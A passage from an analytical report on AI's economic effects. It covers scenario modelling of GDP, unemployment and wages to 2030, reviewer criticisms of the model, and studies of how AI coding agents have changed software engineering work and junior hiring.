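| Extreme | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 | 14.4% | 13.4% |

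The approximation gives too high a figure for large changes. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, so further savings on those tasks matter less. The modest gain is close to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, although his estimate covers ten years. The extreme gain is about twenty times the modest one, even though none of the three AI inputs is more than three times its modest value.

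GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest. In the substantial scenario, the country has about 14 percent more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI, which adds 5 or 6 percent to output. Investment therefore contributes more to GDP than the productivity gain that prompted it.

### From automated tasks to unemployment

Suppose accounting firms start leaving invoice matching to AI. They now spend on software and computing power the money they used to pay people for that work. Across the economy, demand for capital rises faster than firms can build more of it, so its owners' yearly return rises from 6.5 percent to 7.0 percent in the substantial scenario and to 8.3 percent in the extreme one.

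Firms then need fewer people for cognitive work. The main reason is net displacement, meaning the work that AI takes over minus the new work it creates for people:

net displacement = (1 − ρ) × ψ × *m* × *d*

This comes to 1 percent of all the work people do in the modest scenario, 7 percent in the substantial one and 27 percent in the extreme one.

Augmentation also reduces the number of workers a little, because the model's elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If AI lets bookkeepers do 57 percent more work at the same cost, the price of bookkeeping falls, but clients buy only about 25 percent more of it. Roughly 80 bookkeepers are then needed for every 100 needed before.

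A richer economy needs more of everything else. Anthropic gives construction as an example. If AI speeds up designs and permits, more building projects can start, and builders become scarce. Their wages rise, and some office workers would be better off moving into construction.

If pay in cognitive occupations fell immediately to the level at which employers wanted all the available workers, there would be little extra unemployment. The paper instead assumes that pay closes only half the gap each year. Until pay has fallen far enough, employers want fewer workers than are available.

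In the model, employers first stop replacing people who leave, and lay people off only if that is not enough. In normal times about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month, so employers could shrink their staff by about 7 percent a year without dismissing anyone. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years. Employers could make almost all of that reduction by leaving vacancies unfilled, much as the companies Anthropic interviewed in November described. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls too fast for employers to rely on unfilled vacancies alone.

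People who lose cognitive jobs then have to search for work, and few of the openings are in their own field. A μ of 0.17 means that an unemployed bookkeeper's chance of being hired in the other group is 17 percent of the chance of someone from that group. This value matches normal times, when about one in seven people who find work change groups. Korinek and colleagues lower it in the other scenarios, partly because managers and professionals change groups 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office staff. They also expect changing groups to be harder when many people try at once. The extreme scenario does help these workers in one way, by assuming that the growing occupations advertise their new jobs five times as fast as in the modest scenario.

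In the substantial scenario, about 2.5 percent of all workers have lost knowledge jobs by 2030. This includes 1.8 percent of all workers who have found work in the other group and 0.7 percent who still need to.

### The results for 2030

| Outcome | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with the path without AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
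| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wage compared with the path without AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations, same comparison | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

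In the substantial scenario, the economy changes more than a reader would expect from the unemployment figure alone. Growth is 5.4 percent, higher than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labor share falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

Overall unemployment in the extreme scenario would exceed its full-year peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* noted that it would also fall within the 10 to 20 percent range that Amodei warned of in 2025.

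The 15.4 percent is the growth rate at the end of the simulation, and nothing in the model implies that it would last. Most of that growth comes from AI taking over work people used to do, which can happen only once. Once AI did all cognitive work, further growth from AI would require it to become cheaper or better at the same tasks. The scenario is therefore a very fast rise to a richer economy rather than explosive growth.

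### Why wages can fall while output rises

In the extreme scenario, output is 1.32 times what it would have been without AI, but labor's share of it falls from 60 to 45.2 percent. These changes almost cancel out, leaving total pay 0.5 percent higher than without AI. The average wage still rises by 9.7 percent, but only because fewer people share the total pay, as the proportion of the labor force with a job drops from about 96 to 88 percent.

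The paper's approximate formula for the average wage shows where the rest of the gain goes:

change in wage ≈ *m* × *d* × *a* − ⅔ × (change in the cost of using capital)

In the substantial scenario, the first part is 5.4 percent. The cost of using capital, including wear, rises by about 4.5 percent, which subtracts 3 points and leaves 2.4, though the exact figure is closer to 2. If firms could add any amount of capital at the old price, workers would eventually receive the whole productivity gain, including gains from automating their own tasks.

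The average wage falls if automation moves a lot of work to capital but saves little money. When AI takes over a bookkeeper's task, the entire wage for that task goes to capital, even if AI does the work only slightly more cheaply. Demand for capital then rises a lot, but there is little extra output to share. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

In one example, Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and changing occupation, and assumed that capital would expand slowly. GDP was still 7.2 percent higher, but total pay fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of the GDP expected without AI. Keeping cognitive workers' incomes where they would have been without AI would have taken 84 percent of the economic gain, compared with roughly a third in the extreme scenario. The gains from a moderately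 useful AI could therefore be harder to share fairly than the gains from a very powerful one.

### Two assumptions that are not about AI

The speed at which the economy adds capital is an input called ε (epsilon), the elasticity of capital supply. The paper sets it at 3, so the amount of capital rises by 3 percent when the cost of using it rises by 1 percent. This is half the value that Benjamin Moll and colleagues used for the long run, but still higher than past saving over five years would suggest. Korinek and colleagues lean high because investors around the world can pay for computing power, and companies can build it within a year or two. Different values change the results a good deal:

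| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 (used in the paper) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

More capital raises output and also benefits workers. If shortages of chips or electricity kept firms from expanding quickly, AI would raise GDP by less and could also lower the average wage. A local ban on data centers might protect nearby residents from higher bills, but by this reasoning national limits would do little for pay.

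The other assumption is how quickly pay in cognitive occupations adjusts, which the paper calls ξ (xi). The next table shows the extreme scenario for different values of ξ, with the same AI each time.

| Share of the pay gap that closes each year | Cognitive wage | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half (used in the paper) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
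| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Unemployment in the extreme scenario can be lower than today's or higher than at any time since the Second World War, depending on how quickly employers adjust pay. Economists don't agree on this speed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, which suggests slow adjustment, but the pay they offer new staff moves almost one for one with productivity, which suggests fast adjustment. Korinek and colleagues chose a middle value, partly because pay cuts became common in the downturns of 2009 and 2020.

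The 11.9 percent figure repeated in headlines is therefore one of the model's less reliable results. The finding that cognitive workers would lose a great deal is much more reliable, because at every speed in the table they lose heavily in either pay or jobs. If they keep their jobs but earn 42 percent less than they otherwise would have, that is still a poor labor market outcome for people who live on their wages.

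### Why research adds so little

The research loop behind the theories of explosive growth has almost no effect in the Institute's model. Research receives a set share of GDP, rising from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, the research budget is about a third bigger by 2030. Because new ideas get harder to find, an increase of that size would take decades to raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent. By 2030 the stock is 0.6 percent larger.

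Research in the model doesn't improve AI, so a user who expects AI to improve itself has to enter a larger gain per task. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would likely require self-improving AI, but the model does not calculate how, or how quickly, AI would improve itself. Korinek and colleagues accept that their figure for research is probably a lower bound.

Jack Clark said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in October 2026 that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. He added that such growth would require new industries and inventions. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that when he gave the figure, he also argued that AI was starting to accelerate science as a whole.

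The $44 trillion comes from the extreme scenario, but nearly all of the increase in that scenario comes from automated office work and the capital that performs it. The model contains no new industries. If Clark is right about science, output could grow faster than in the extreme scenario, but the model is not evidence that he is right.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also asked the public for inputs. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation.

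The survey listed eight tasks as measures of AI's abilities, from routine emails and a small business's monthly bookkeeping to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Twenty-four percent of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 58 percent thought it would be able to by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

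| Input | Median answer | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks, *m* | 0.44 | Between substantial and extreme |
| Diffusion, *d* | 0.40 | Substantial |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.44 | Substantial |
| Automation share, ψ | 0.47 | Modest |
| Ease of changing occupation, μ | 0.064 (about 8 months to find a job) | Between substantial and extreme |

When the researchers ran each respondent's answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About 10 percent of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

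The survey did not ask Americans about GDP or unemployment, so the figure of 8.6 percent more GDP is not a prediction that most of them made. The results include only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. For inputs the survey left out, including reinstatement and how quickly pay changes, the researchers used the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the results toward the middle.

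Two of the questions also fit the model poorly. The question about time saved was about "today's AI", but the model uses the answer as the gain per task in 2030, which leaves out any improvement people expect. The list of eight tasks probably makes the estimate too high instead. Based on that list, the median cognitive worker thought AI would be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked directly about their own hours, the same group gave a median of 27 percent. Using 27 percent for all cognitive work would make *m* about 0.17, which is lower than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are, or they may know things about their jobs that a list of eight tasks misses.

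### What the reviewers objected to

Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu, Restrepo, Moll and David Autor, commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Their comments led to two of the model's most important features, the rising return to capital and the separate wages for the two groups. Anthropic agreed that many of the remaining criticisms describe real limitations, and it plans to address many of them in later versions.

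The extreme scenario could be worse than the model shows because the model leaves out several things. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture how lost wages reduce spending, which leads to further job losses. It also omits financial crises, including the collapse of an AI investment bubble. But data center spending is currently raising demand, and several reviewers wanted Anthropic to make clearer that the model omits this too. The model's results for the next few years could therefore be either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

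The lack of robots matters most for the 34 percent wage gain outside cognitive work, which depends on those jobs still requiring people. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. A few years is probably too short for robots to take over most building or care work, but investors might be reluctant to train or hire people for it if they expected robots soon afterwards.

The model also leaves out any government response. Retraining could make it easier to change occupation, and income support could keep up spending. Opposition could also slow AI down. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions resistance to data centers and demands to pause AI development among the things the scenarios leave out. Peter McCrory told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" and that one purpose of writing them is to plan for them. That is a reasonable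 defense of leaving policy out of a first version, but the omission means the model can't yet compare policies.

The model doesn't track individual workers. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, so a bookkeeper who becomes a roofer immediately earns as much as an experienced roofer. In studies of displaced workers, those who get new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and people who change occupation lose the most. The model also doesn't distinguish junior from senior staff, so it can't be used to test Clark's argument about experience or Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs.

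The paper's division of occupations into two groups is rough. Anthropic suggests that displaced programmers might move into nursing, but the paper puts nurses, as healthcare practitioners, in the cognitive group that AI affects.

The most basic objection to the model is that its assumptions nearly rule out growth in occupations exposed to AI. It assumes that demand rises only half as fast as prices fall, so every gain from augmentation reduces the number of workers needed. It also caps reinstatement at 1, so new tasks can at most replace the automated ones. But if cheaper software led firms to order far more of it, programming jobs could increase even as AI wrote much of the code. Economists' estimates of the price elasticity of demand range from below 1 to above 1, and it probably differs between occupations, so a single value for all cognitive work may be wrong for programmers even if it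 is right on average.

Some reviewers thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. Moll, who reviewed the draft, has since argued together with Alex Imas that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Fortune lists the conditions Moll thinks such growth would require. AI would have to spread faster than any earlier technology and automate research, people would have to keep buying the goods it makes cheap, there would have to be enough demand for all the new output, and there could be no major cyber incident that destroyed trust in AI. The extreme scenario assumes most of these conditions and shows what would follow, so it does not answer Moll's doubt that they will hold.

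Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* argues instead that extreme forecasts help keep investment in AI going. The article notes that Anthropic's filing to go public implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based on the value of knowledge work worldwide. It also claims that all three scenarios put millions of people out of work, which is wrong for the modest one, where unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone can check the equations, whatever Anthropic's motives are. The criticism about investment has more force against quoting the $44 trillion without the other two scenarios or the unemployment that comes with it.

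### What separates growth with jobs from growth without them

The formula for productivity contains only *m*, *d* and *a*, so it gives the same result whether AI replaces a bookkeeper or helps one. Two economies with the same productivity gain can therefore have very different labor markets.

A mixed case combines the extreme scenario's values for those three inputs with the modest scenario's assumptions that half of AI's work is automation and that one new task appears for every two it automates. By the paper's equations, TFP would still rise by about 13 percent. If workers could move freely, cognitive employment would have to shrink by about 9 percent instead of 23. But GDP would rise by about 24 percent instead of 43, before any losses from unemployment, because less automation also means less new capital.

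The amount of work AI does affects net displacement more than the balance between automation and new tasks. Net displacement is 27 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. AI doing more work accounts for a factor of 7.5, and more automation and fewer new tasks account for the remaining factor of 3.6. Among displaced workers looking for jobs, the number who are unemployed and the number who work for less depend on how easily they can change occupation and how quickly pay adjusts.

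Automation and reinstatement are also among the hardest inputs to measure. In the model, automation means no worker performs the task. But Korinek and colleagues use the Economic Index for the automation share, and the Index can count a conversation as automation even if the person then spends an hour reworking Claude's answer. Even the modest scenario's 50 percent may therefore be too high for the way people use AI now. The Index is also a poor measure of reinstatement because its list of tasks is fixed.

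All three scenarios start from the same amount of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027, so small effects on employment today are compatible with any of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities grow, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity. These are *m*, *d* and *a* in the model, and even if we knew all three, we would not know how many of the tasks remain with people.

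## How software engineering has changed, at Anthropic and elsewhere

In May 2026, the Anthropic Institute wrote that jobs like software engineering were changing radically. The main evidence it had published by then was a study of Anthropic's own staff from the previous summer. Anthropic has since released a larger study of its workforce, and outside researchers have followed hundreds of developers at another company. These studies leave little doubt that engineers now work differently, but it is much less clear that there are fewer of them.

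### What Anthropic knew in May 2026

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Huang, Seethor and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. On average, respondents said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. They thought it made them 50 percent more productive, up from 20 percent. They also estimated that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. Examples included building a small dashboard and tidying up old code.

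These are the impressions of people rating their own employer's product, and the survey was not anonymous. Huang and colleagues also mention a study by the research nonprofit METR, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them work faster. But a more objective measure is consistent with the survey responses. Engineers at Anthropic merged 67 percent more pull requests per day after the company adopted Claude Code. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main version.

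Engineers still supervised nearly everything, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. But they were giving Claude longer assignments. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from about 10 to about 21. So it was fair to say that an engineer's day at Anthropic had changed "radically", but the study had no data on hiring.

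Anthropic had other evidence that it had not yet published when the agenda appeared, and the public learned the details in October. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, its staff began discussing lower demand for junior engineers in January 2026. In April the company surveyed its managers, and about one in three in machine learning reported that AI had led them to reduce hiring, as did one in five in software engineering. The agenda's remark that Anthropic's internal economy had started to shift may refer to changes like these.

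### The October study of Anthropic's workforce

For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Nathan Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output, calendars and hiring assessments with 17 interviews. Two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic. Wilmers is a professor at MIT and Regina Catipon works for the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

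In March 2026, Anthropic's AI agents together worked more hours than its employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees, not counting agents that ran on their own. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to 1. But an hour of an agent's work is not worth an hour of a person's, since an engineer can, for example, set ten agents to work on the same bug and throw away nine of the results.

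Output per person is more informative:

| Output per person | May 2026 compared with December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Code commits per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 times |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |
| Invoices per accounts payable employee | 1.4 times |

Commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, grew far more than anything that depends on people outside the company, such as customers and job applicants. Invoice processing rose by only 40 percent, even though the company's staff use Claude for almost everything, so an ordinary accounting firm should probably not expect a fivefold gain.

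To see whether AI caused the increase in code, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who did not. Output rose sharply after adoption. But engineers chose when to adopt, and some may have done so just as they started a larger project. The researchers also found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in how often people later deleted it, removed it because of a bug or reversed the commit. Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code is not necessarily better code. The count would also rise if agents saved their work more often than people do.

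Human attention now limits all this output. Claude spends about 80 percent of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and engineers and researchers would need 424 hours a week, according to Financial Express. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents. The share of their Claude sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. They also spend more time in meetings, with a 16 percent increase among technical staff who manage nobody.

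Amodei described this situation in May when he said that the part of a job AI can't do would expand to fill people's time. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) connects it to an older finding from industrial safety research that automation gives people different work, not less. He also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs little, so an engineer who leaves several idle while thinking about a design may be using their time well.

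### Fewer juniors in a growing company

Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all its technical staff. Performance engineers, who make programs run faster, felt the change especially strongly, and one interviewee said it changed the team's needs almost overnight.

Over the past year Anthropic also tripled in size, to more than 3,500 people, and hired more technical staff than before. The technical share of employees fell from 61 to 56 percent, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. If the company had grown from 1,000 employees to 3,000, its technical staff would have risen from 610 to 1,680, and the juniors among them from about 130 to 235. Anthropic therefore probably employs more junior engineers than it did a year ago. But with juniors still at 21 percent, the company in this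 example would employ about 350 of them, so more than 100 beginners were not hired, although nobody lost a job.

The fall in juniors' share of new hires can mislead in the same way. If Anthropic hired three times as many technical people as before, it would still be hiring the same number of juniors after their share fell from 27 to 9 percent.

The shift may have causes other than AI. A famous company about to sell shares to the public can attract experienced people who would not have joined two years earlier, and a company that triples in a year needs managers. The survey of managers is better evidence that AI played a part, because they were asked directly. But most of them did not say they were hiring less because of AI.

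Anthropic's existing staff have mostly moved to other work instead of leaving. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a product design team that used to write short text for the website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. This spring the team gave that work to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025.

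A company growing as fast as Anthropic can almost always find another place for such a team, but most employers can't. Wilmers and colleagues accept that much of what Anthropic does would not work across the economy. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* notes that Anthropic's sales have grown so fast that it can expand its staff while hiring fewer people per dollar of revenue than earlier technology companies did. At a company with flat revenue, the same change in productivity could lead to layoffs.

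Outside researchers also questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, because it appeared shortly before Anthropic's share listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) describes a companion report that Anthropic released on the same day, comparing the answers of 1,334 employees with a poll of 10,980 US adults. These appear to be the adults Morning Consult polled for Korinek and colleagues' model. Only about a quarter of them thought AI could already produce working software, at a time when Anthropic's engineers were leaving much of their coding to agents. The employees clearly know more about what AI can do, but they aren't necessarily better than the public at forecasting its effect on jobs. They have no special knowledge of how quickly a hospital or a city government will adopt it, and people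 who expect dramatic progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer support software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

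The company reached the target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them. The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice.

He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, and with that of coworkers whose use of AI did not change in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 percent by April 2026, well short of the full doubling. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. That seems likely, but the estimates still leave a wide range for how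 much of the doubling AI caused.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers apparently did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They also produced about twice as many new features. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44 percent in newer code but by only 12 percent in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Many banks and government agencies run on much older code, so they may gain less.

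The study was not about employment, but its figures imply that the number of people writing code grew by roughly half, since total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer rose 2.1-fold. Some of the increase may be managers who had rarely written code before, since managers showed the largest gains. Still, the company doubled output per developer without reducing the number of people writing code.

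Reviewing this code became the bottleneck, much as at Anthropic. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewers checked 84 percent, up from 19 percent. Only 21 percent received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39 percent. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is some reassurance about quality, but reversals don't capture security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

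Human review is also declining in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. For "fleet operators", contributors who appear to run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent. Ordinary pull requests written with AI received somewhat less review than those with no sign of AI, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who contributed them. The decline therefore seems to come mainly from the heaviest automation.

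### Who can direct a coding agent

If agents write the code, knowing how to code may matter less. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tests this with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each session and judged who made the decisions, how well the person understood the task and whether it succeeded.

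People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Software professionals reached a verified success in 34 percent of sessions that produced code, and everyone else did in 29 percent. A verified success required hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests. By a looser standard that included partial success, the rates were almost equal, at 89 and 88 percent.

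Understanding the task mattered more than occupation. Novices at a task reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least an intermediate grasp of it. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert here if they know exactly which rules an invoice-matching script must follow and notice when it gets one wrong.

These numbers warrant caution. Expertise and success are both rated from the same transcript, so a session that goes smoothly may make the person look more expert. Lawyers who use Claude Code are unusual among lawyers, and they may choose easier programs to build than engineers do. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

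The result fits what happened inside the company, where coding sessions by non-technical employees rose about 45-fold between August 2025 and May 2026. One sales representative built a dashboard and a system for tracking deals in three to four hours. Wilmers and colleagues think such coding partly explains why the technical share of the workforce fell. Sales staff can now do some small projects that engineers would otherwise have done, though many such projects would never have been assigned to an engineer.

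The study is harder to reconcile with the preference for senior staff. Clark argued that AI makes long experience much more valuable. In these sessions, however, most of the benefit came from moving beyond the novice level, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. He and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers. On this evidence, a junior engineer with a working knowledge of the field can use an agent almost as well as a senior one.

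A possible explanation is that senior engineers have too little attention to spare. New junior engineers need help from the same senior people the agents are already waiting for, and used to free up some of those people's time by taking over simple work. If Claude does the simple work, juniors still need the help but save senior engineers less time. That would reduce junior hiring even if juniors gained as much from AI as anyone else.

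### How beginners would become experts

In the 2025 interviews, Anthropic's engineers had already raised the agenda's question about beginners. Several said that when they hunted for bugs themselves, they read a lot of unrelated code and learned how the whole system worked. Claude now takes them straight to the bug. One senior engineer felt safe using it because of years spent learning "the hard way", and thought a beginner would need to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

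People need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose those skills by relying on Claude, which Huang and colleagues call a "paradox of supervision". A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as clever in a dangerous way, the sort of idea a talented junior engineer might have. Only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

Beginners are also learning less from colleagues. Some senior staff at Anthropic said that juniors came to them with fewer questions. Developers learn from reviewers' written comments too, and there were fewer of these at the company that He and colleagues studied.

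Other engineers are more hopeful. The one who missed juniors' questions also said that juniors now get better answers and learn faster. Some compare the change to earlier ones in programming. Most engineers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand when newer languages did it for them, and few need that skill today. The comparison is imperfect because programmers seldom have to check how the language handled the memory, while they do have to check what an agent wrote. If agents become reliable enough that nobody needs to check their work, the loss of skill will matter much less, but employers will also have much less need for engineers.

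None of this evidence follows beginners over time. People who learned to program with agents from the start have only just begun their careers, so nobody can yet know how good they will be in ten years. The Claude Code study suggests that a working grasp of a field may be enough for most tasks, but it measured success within a session, and a bad design decision may not cause trouble for years.

People can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. EconoTimes' *Companies Investing in AI Favor Experienced Workers as Newcomer Opportunities Narrow* reports that over the past year US employers advertised more jobs for experienced workers and fewer for newcomers, and that companies could later run short of leaders. According to Observer's *A.I. Is Eroding the ‘Bottom Rungs’ of Career Ladders, Harvard Researchers Warn* (2025), Harvard researchers have also warned that AI may remove the "bottom rungs"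 of career ladders, on which much of graduates' later pay growth depends.

The remedies so far are modest. Some engineers at Anthropic occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice. The company supports CodePath and other organizations that are adapting computer science courses to AI. It is also building a system to identify at-risk jobs early so that it can move the people in them to other work. Wilmers and colleagues concede, in a passage quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, that protecting current employees does nothing for people a company never hires. They call for government help with retraining and income.

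Retraining and income support don't give employers a reason to hire beginners, and the reason they already had is getting weaker. A company that pays to train a junior engineer can lose them to a competitor. Companies accepted this risk when juniors did useful work from the first month. If agents do that work more cheaply, every company would prefer to hire engineers trained elsewhere, and the industry could run out of them. A shortage would eventually raise senior engineers' pay and make training worthwhile again, but only after several years in which too few people had entered the profession.

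Employers could now, for example, keep human reviewers on beginners' code even when an AI reviewer has approved it, and ask beginners to explain a change before they merge it. These steps would cost little money, but they take up attention, which companies are short of, so presumably many will not take them unless they expect to need the beginners later.

### Whether there are fewer software jobs

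If AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, programmers should be among the first to lose theirs. They rank highest of all occupations on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, at 75 percent, according to TechInformed. In the wider group of computing and mathematical occupations, Claude covers 33 percent of tasks, although language models could in theory help with 94 percent.

Recent figures are mixed and do not show a collapse. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US listings for software jobs had risen 15 percent, with senior and AI-related positions leading the recovery, while employment among young developers had fallen 20 percent. Both figures can be right if companies want more engineers but not inexperienced ones, because listings count the jobs companies hope to fill rather than the people already employed. *AI Really Is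 Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) also reported a steep fall in entry-level openings for computer science graduates in New York City.

Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, is less optimistic about engineers in general. He uses job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and career records for 124 million professionals. In November he concluded that demand for engineers had stalled and demand for designers was at a record low, while product managers, who decide what a team should build, were doing well. This is roughly what you would expect if AI took over execution and left people to choose the goals. Technology companies were still hiring quickly, but mostly outside software.

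Australia's technology workforce is shrinking for the first time and job advertisements are at historic lows, according to Information Age's *'Very disheartening'*. A recruiter quoted there blames tighter economic conditions and a correction after the hiring rush of 2021 and 2022, and does not mention AI. American companies went through the same correction, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in young developers' employment is due to AI. Anthropic's research found only suggestive evidence that hiring of young workers had slowed across occupations exposed to AI.

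The agenda's claim is therefore right about how the work has changed. At companies that use agents heavily, engineers write much less code by hand and spend more of their time deciding what to build and checking what agents have done. It is unclear how typical those companies are, or whether the extra code leads to more finished software. The number of software jobs has changed much less. Anthropic and the company that He and colleagues studied both have more people writing code than before, and in the United States demand seems to have leveled off or partly recovered rather than collapsed.

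The change in employment is in who gets the jobs. Several independent sources provide evidence that employers now prefer experienced engineers, and some managers at Anthropic give AI as the reason. Total employment is a poor measure of this shift, because a company that replaces each departing junior with a senior engineer keeps the same headcount.

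## Whether AI has reduced employment so far

Employment in an occupation changes for many reasons. US interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Around the same time, companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back, and many offices were still adjusting to remote work. An economist who finds fewer young bookkeepers in 2026 than in 2022 therefore can't assume that AI caused the decline.

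Economists usually compare changes in employment between workers whose jobs AI affects a lot and workers whose jobs it barely affects, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the number of bookkeepers fell by 3 percent while the number of electricians rose by 1 percent. The difference is 4 percentage points, and anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession, doesn't change it. This difference measures AI's effect only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, which is hard to establish because they also differ in pay, education and many other ways.

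### Observed exposure, worked through for a bookkeeper

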